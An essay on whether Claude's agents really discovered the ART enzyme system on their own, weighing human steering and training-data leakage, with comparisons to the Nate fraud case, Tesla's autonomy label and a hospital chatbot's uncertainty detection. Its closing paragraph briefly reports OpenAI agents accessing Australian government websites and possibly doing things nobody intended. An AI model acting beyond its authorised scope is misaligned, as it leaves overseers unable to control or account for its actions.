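On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, and its gene sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. This layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and does not know what it does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

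Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes the search as Anthropic's preprint presents it. Staff gave the agents one research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to review. ART came from a side path, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye". Before reporting it, the agent counted the repeats, checked whether any known system looked similar and searched for earlier publications.

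*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, makes a reasonable case against the explanation that programmers had fixed the steps. It contrasts the agents with ordinary search programs, which sort DNA by features that someone chose in advance and miss whatever falls outside them. It also cites the session transcripts and reports signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. Together, the transcripts and signals support the view that the model noticed the repeats in the sequence it was reading. They are weaker evidence about why an agent was reading that stretch of DNA.

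People contributed more than the phrase "high-level direction" suggests. Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases because, in bacteria and similar organisms, these enzymes often sit beside a partner protein and RNA that doesn't code for protein, so they already knew the surrounding area was worth searching. After the search, people picked ART for further work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the preprint on this later phase: "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Yet Anthropic had announced that its scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, was more careful and credited the find "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude.

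Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim within days. He said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this, but had shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts.

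Mestre's objections match two of the rival explanations. He wondered at first whether Anthropic had trained later models on his team's conversations, which would mean that the answer was already in what the system had been given. In the CNN story *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), he called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's. He did not accuse the company of copying on purpose. He thought it more likely that Anthropic's staff had steered the search more than the company let on, which is the explanation from human choices.

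Anthropic's reply dealt mostly with the conversations. In a New York Times story, reprinted as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the company denied having trained Claude on user transcripts and said its biology team cannot see them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication on ART. If the denial is true, it rules out the most direct route from Mestre's work to the model, but it does not answer the point about steering. The company's evidence on that point is the preprint's account of 21.5 hours without intervention, which could be accurate and still leave out choices that staff made beforehand, such as how to word the brief or how many earlier searches to try.

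*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that several biologists raised a different objection. They said that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many researchers knew about these systems. These objections affect whether ART counts as a discovery, and Mestre's priority affects who found it first. Neither settles whether the agents acted on their own, since an agent can independently find something that people already know.

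The following records would go a long way towards deciding the matter.

| Record | Favours Anthropic's account if | Favours another explanation if |
|---|---|---|
| The research brief and the agents' standing instructions | They asked only for new enzyme systems | They mentioned repeats or the viruses where Mestre's team had found them |
| Transcripts of all 949 sessions, and of any earlier trial searches | An agent opened the side path without a prompt from a person | Staff had adjusted the search until something like ART appeared |
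| The 19 reports and the notes on choosing between them | The agents' own report identified the repeats as unusual | A person saw the importance of a passing remark |
| The model's training data, with the dates of the Copenhagen conversations | Nothing from the conversations appears there | The data include descriptions of the unpublished work |

An outside auditor could examine the training data and the conversations without making either public. Mestre's team would have to agree to show the auditor the material it holds, and may have reasons not to.

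New runs could add evidence that old records lack. Researchers could give the agents the same brief twenty times and count how often they report ART. In some runs, they could scramble the order of the letters in the repeats while leaving the enzyme's gene intact. An agent that reads the DNA should find nothing unusual there, whereas one that recalls an earlier description might still report an array. Researchers could also plant artificial repeats beside other enzymes, where no published or private work could have described them. For comparison, they could run a conventional rule-based program that searches for repeats near every reverse transcriptase. If it listed ART among a handful of candidates, the agents' main contribution would have been the idea of looking, which a biologist could also have had.

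Anthropic's own account supports, at most, the claim that agents chose their analyses for 21.5 hours, within a search that people had designed, and flagged an unusual array. People then selected the array, directed the follow-up analysis and did the laboratory work. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, wrote in Smithsonian magazine that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own", which is fair for the initial search but overstates the AI's role in the work as a whole.

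### When people do the work

Prosecutors allege that people did practically everything the company behind the shopping app Nate credited to AI. The company promised that users could buy from any online shop with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, said the app could do this "without human intervention", apart from edge cases in which the AI failed. On 9 April 2025 the US Attorney for the Southern District of New York charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The figures in the indictment are the government's allegations.

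Prosecutors say Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which sued him in a parallel civil case, puts the figure at more than $42 million. The indictment alleges that the app's real automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Nate ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all of their money.

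The automation rate at the centre of the case is a simple fraction,

automated orders / all orders,

but its value depends on what counts as automated. If software fills in the delivery address and a person presses "buy", one company might record an automated order and another a manual one. An investor should ask for the share of orders that no person touched, together with the log behind it. That would also have put a number on "edge cases", a phrase that fits a system which fails once in a thousand orders and equally one that fails every time.

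A product demonstration would have been little help, because the user sees only that the order went through, and a fast enough contractor looks the same as software. An investor could have learned more by placing several hundred orders within a minute, when few contractors were on duty, and checking whether the waiting time rose. Software can also slow down under a heavy load, so a delay would have justified a demand for the logs but would not have proved that people were involved.

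The allegations against Saniger concern deliberate deception, unlike the dispute over ART, in which both sides agree that a model did a large part of the search. But in both cases, a record of what people did, made as they worked, is relevant evidence that a company can't easily replace with anything it shows afterwards.

### When run-time choices pass for mere automation

People also make the opposite mistake of describing a system as simple automation when it chose its steps while running. El Arab and colleagues warn that treating every system called an "agent" as one makes the evidence look more mature than it is, and that leaving out systems without the label can hide how much work people have handed over.

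In November 2020, in a dispute over Tesla's driving software, a Tesla lawyer told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the company's new feature for city streets was Level 2 driver assistance and therefore not autonomous under state rules. The feature used its cameras to steer through junctions, change lanes and decide when to yield. Companies that test autonomous cars in California need a permit and must report collisions and each time a test driver takes over. Tesla did not have to make those reports for customers who tried the feature on public roads.

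In Tesla's favour, its drivers had to watch the road at all times, as they do at Level 2. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, argued in 2022 that the company was really testing a more autonomous system and that the Level 2 label let it avoid the rules for such tests. The SAE scale partly supports them, because a prototype designed for Level 4 stays at that level while someone supervises it. In January 2022 the department said it was reconsidering its position. A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, partly because the software could go straight on from a turn-only lane. Takeover reports might have revealed such behaviour earlier, though Tesla collected data from its cars and may have known already.

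A hospital study shows how the mistake can hide a risk even where nobody disputes the label. In a trial with 2,164 analysed patients, also described by El Arab and colleagues, an audio chatbot answered most questions at an outpatient reception desk. When the system detected uncertainty, it alerted a nurse, who could correct the answer. "Automated reception with nurse oversight" would naturally describe both this system and the telephone service of Kini and colleagues. But the nurses who checked the telephone service saw every call, whereas at the reception desk the system's own uncertainty detection determined which answers got immediate review. It failed to flag six of the 40 answers that researchers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful, a detection rate of 85%. With only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 71% and 93%.

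The overall safety ratings did not differ significantly from those of nurses working alone, so the trial is no evidence that the chatbot was dangerous. It does show that a hospital should check the detection rate for signs of danger, which a manager who believes that a nurse checks everything would have no reason to do.

Run-time choices can also make small errors build up. Li and colleagues point out that medical agents that work in several steps and use outside tools may pass mistakes along and make it harder to say who is responsible. Suppose each step is right 97% of the time and depends on the one before, and nothing corrects a mistake. Ten steps in a row then succeed with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. A safety test of the individual steps would miss this, as would a test of one fixed sequence if the system can choose a longer one.

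Operators who think of a system as a script also have little reason to record its choices, and reconstructing them later is expensive. OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government websites, and the company has since been searching 50 petabytes of records for signs that its agents did things nobody intended. The review costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny.
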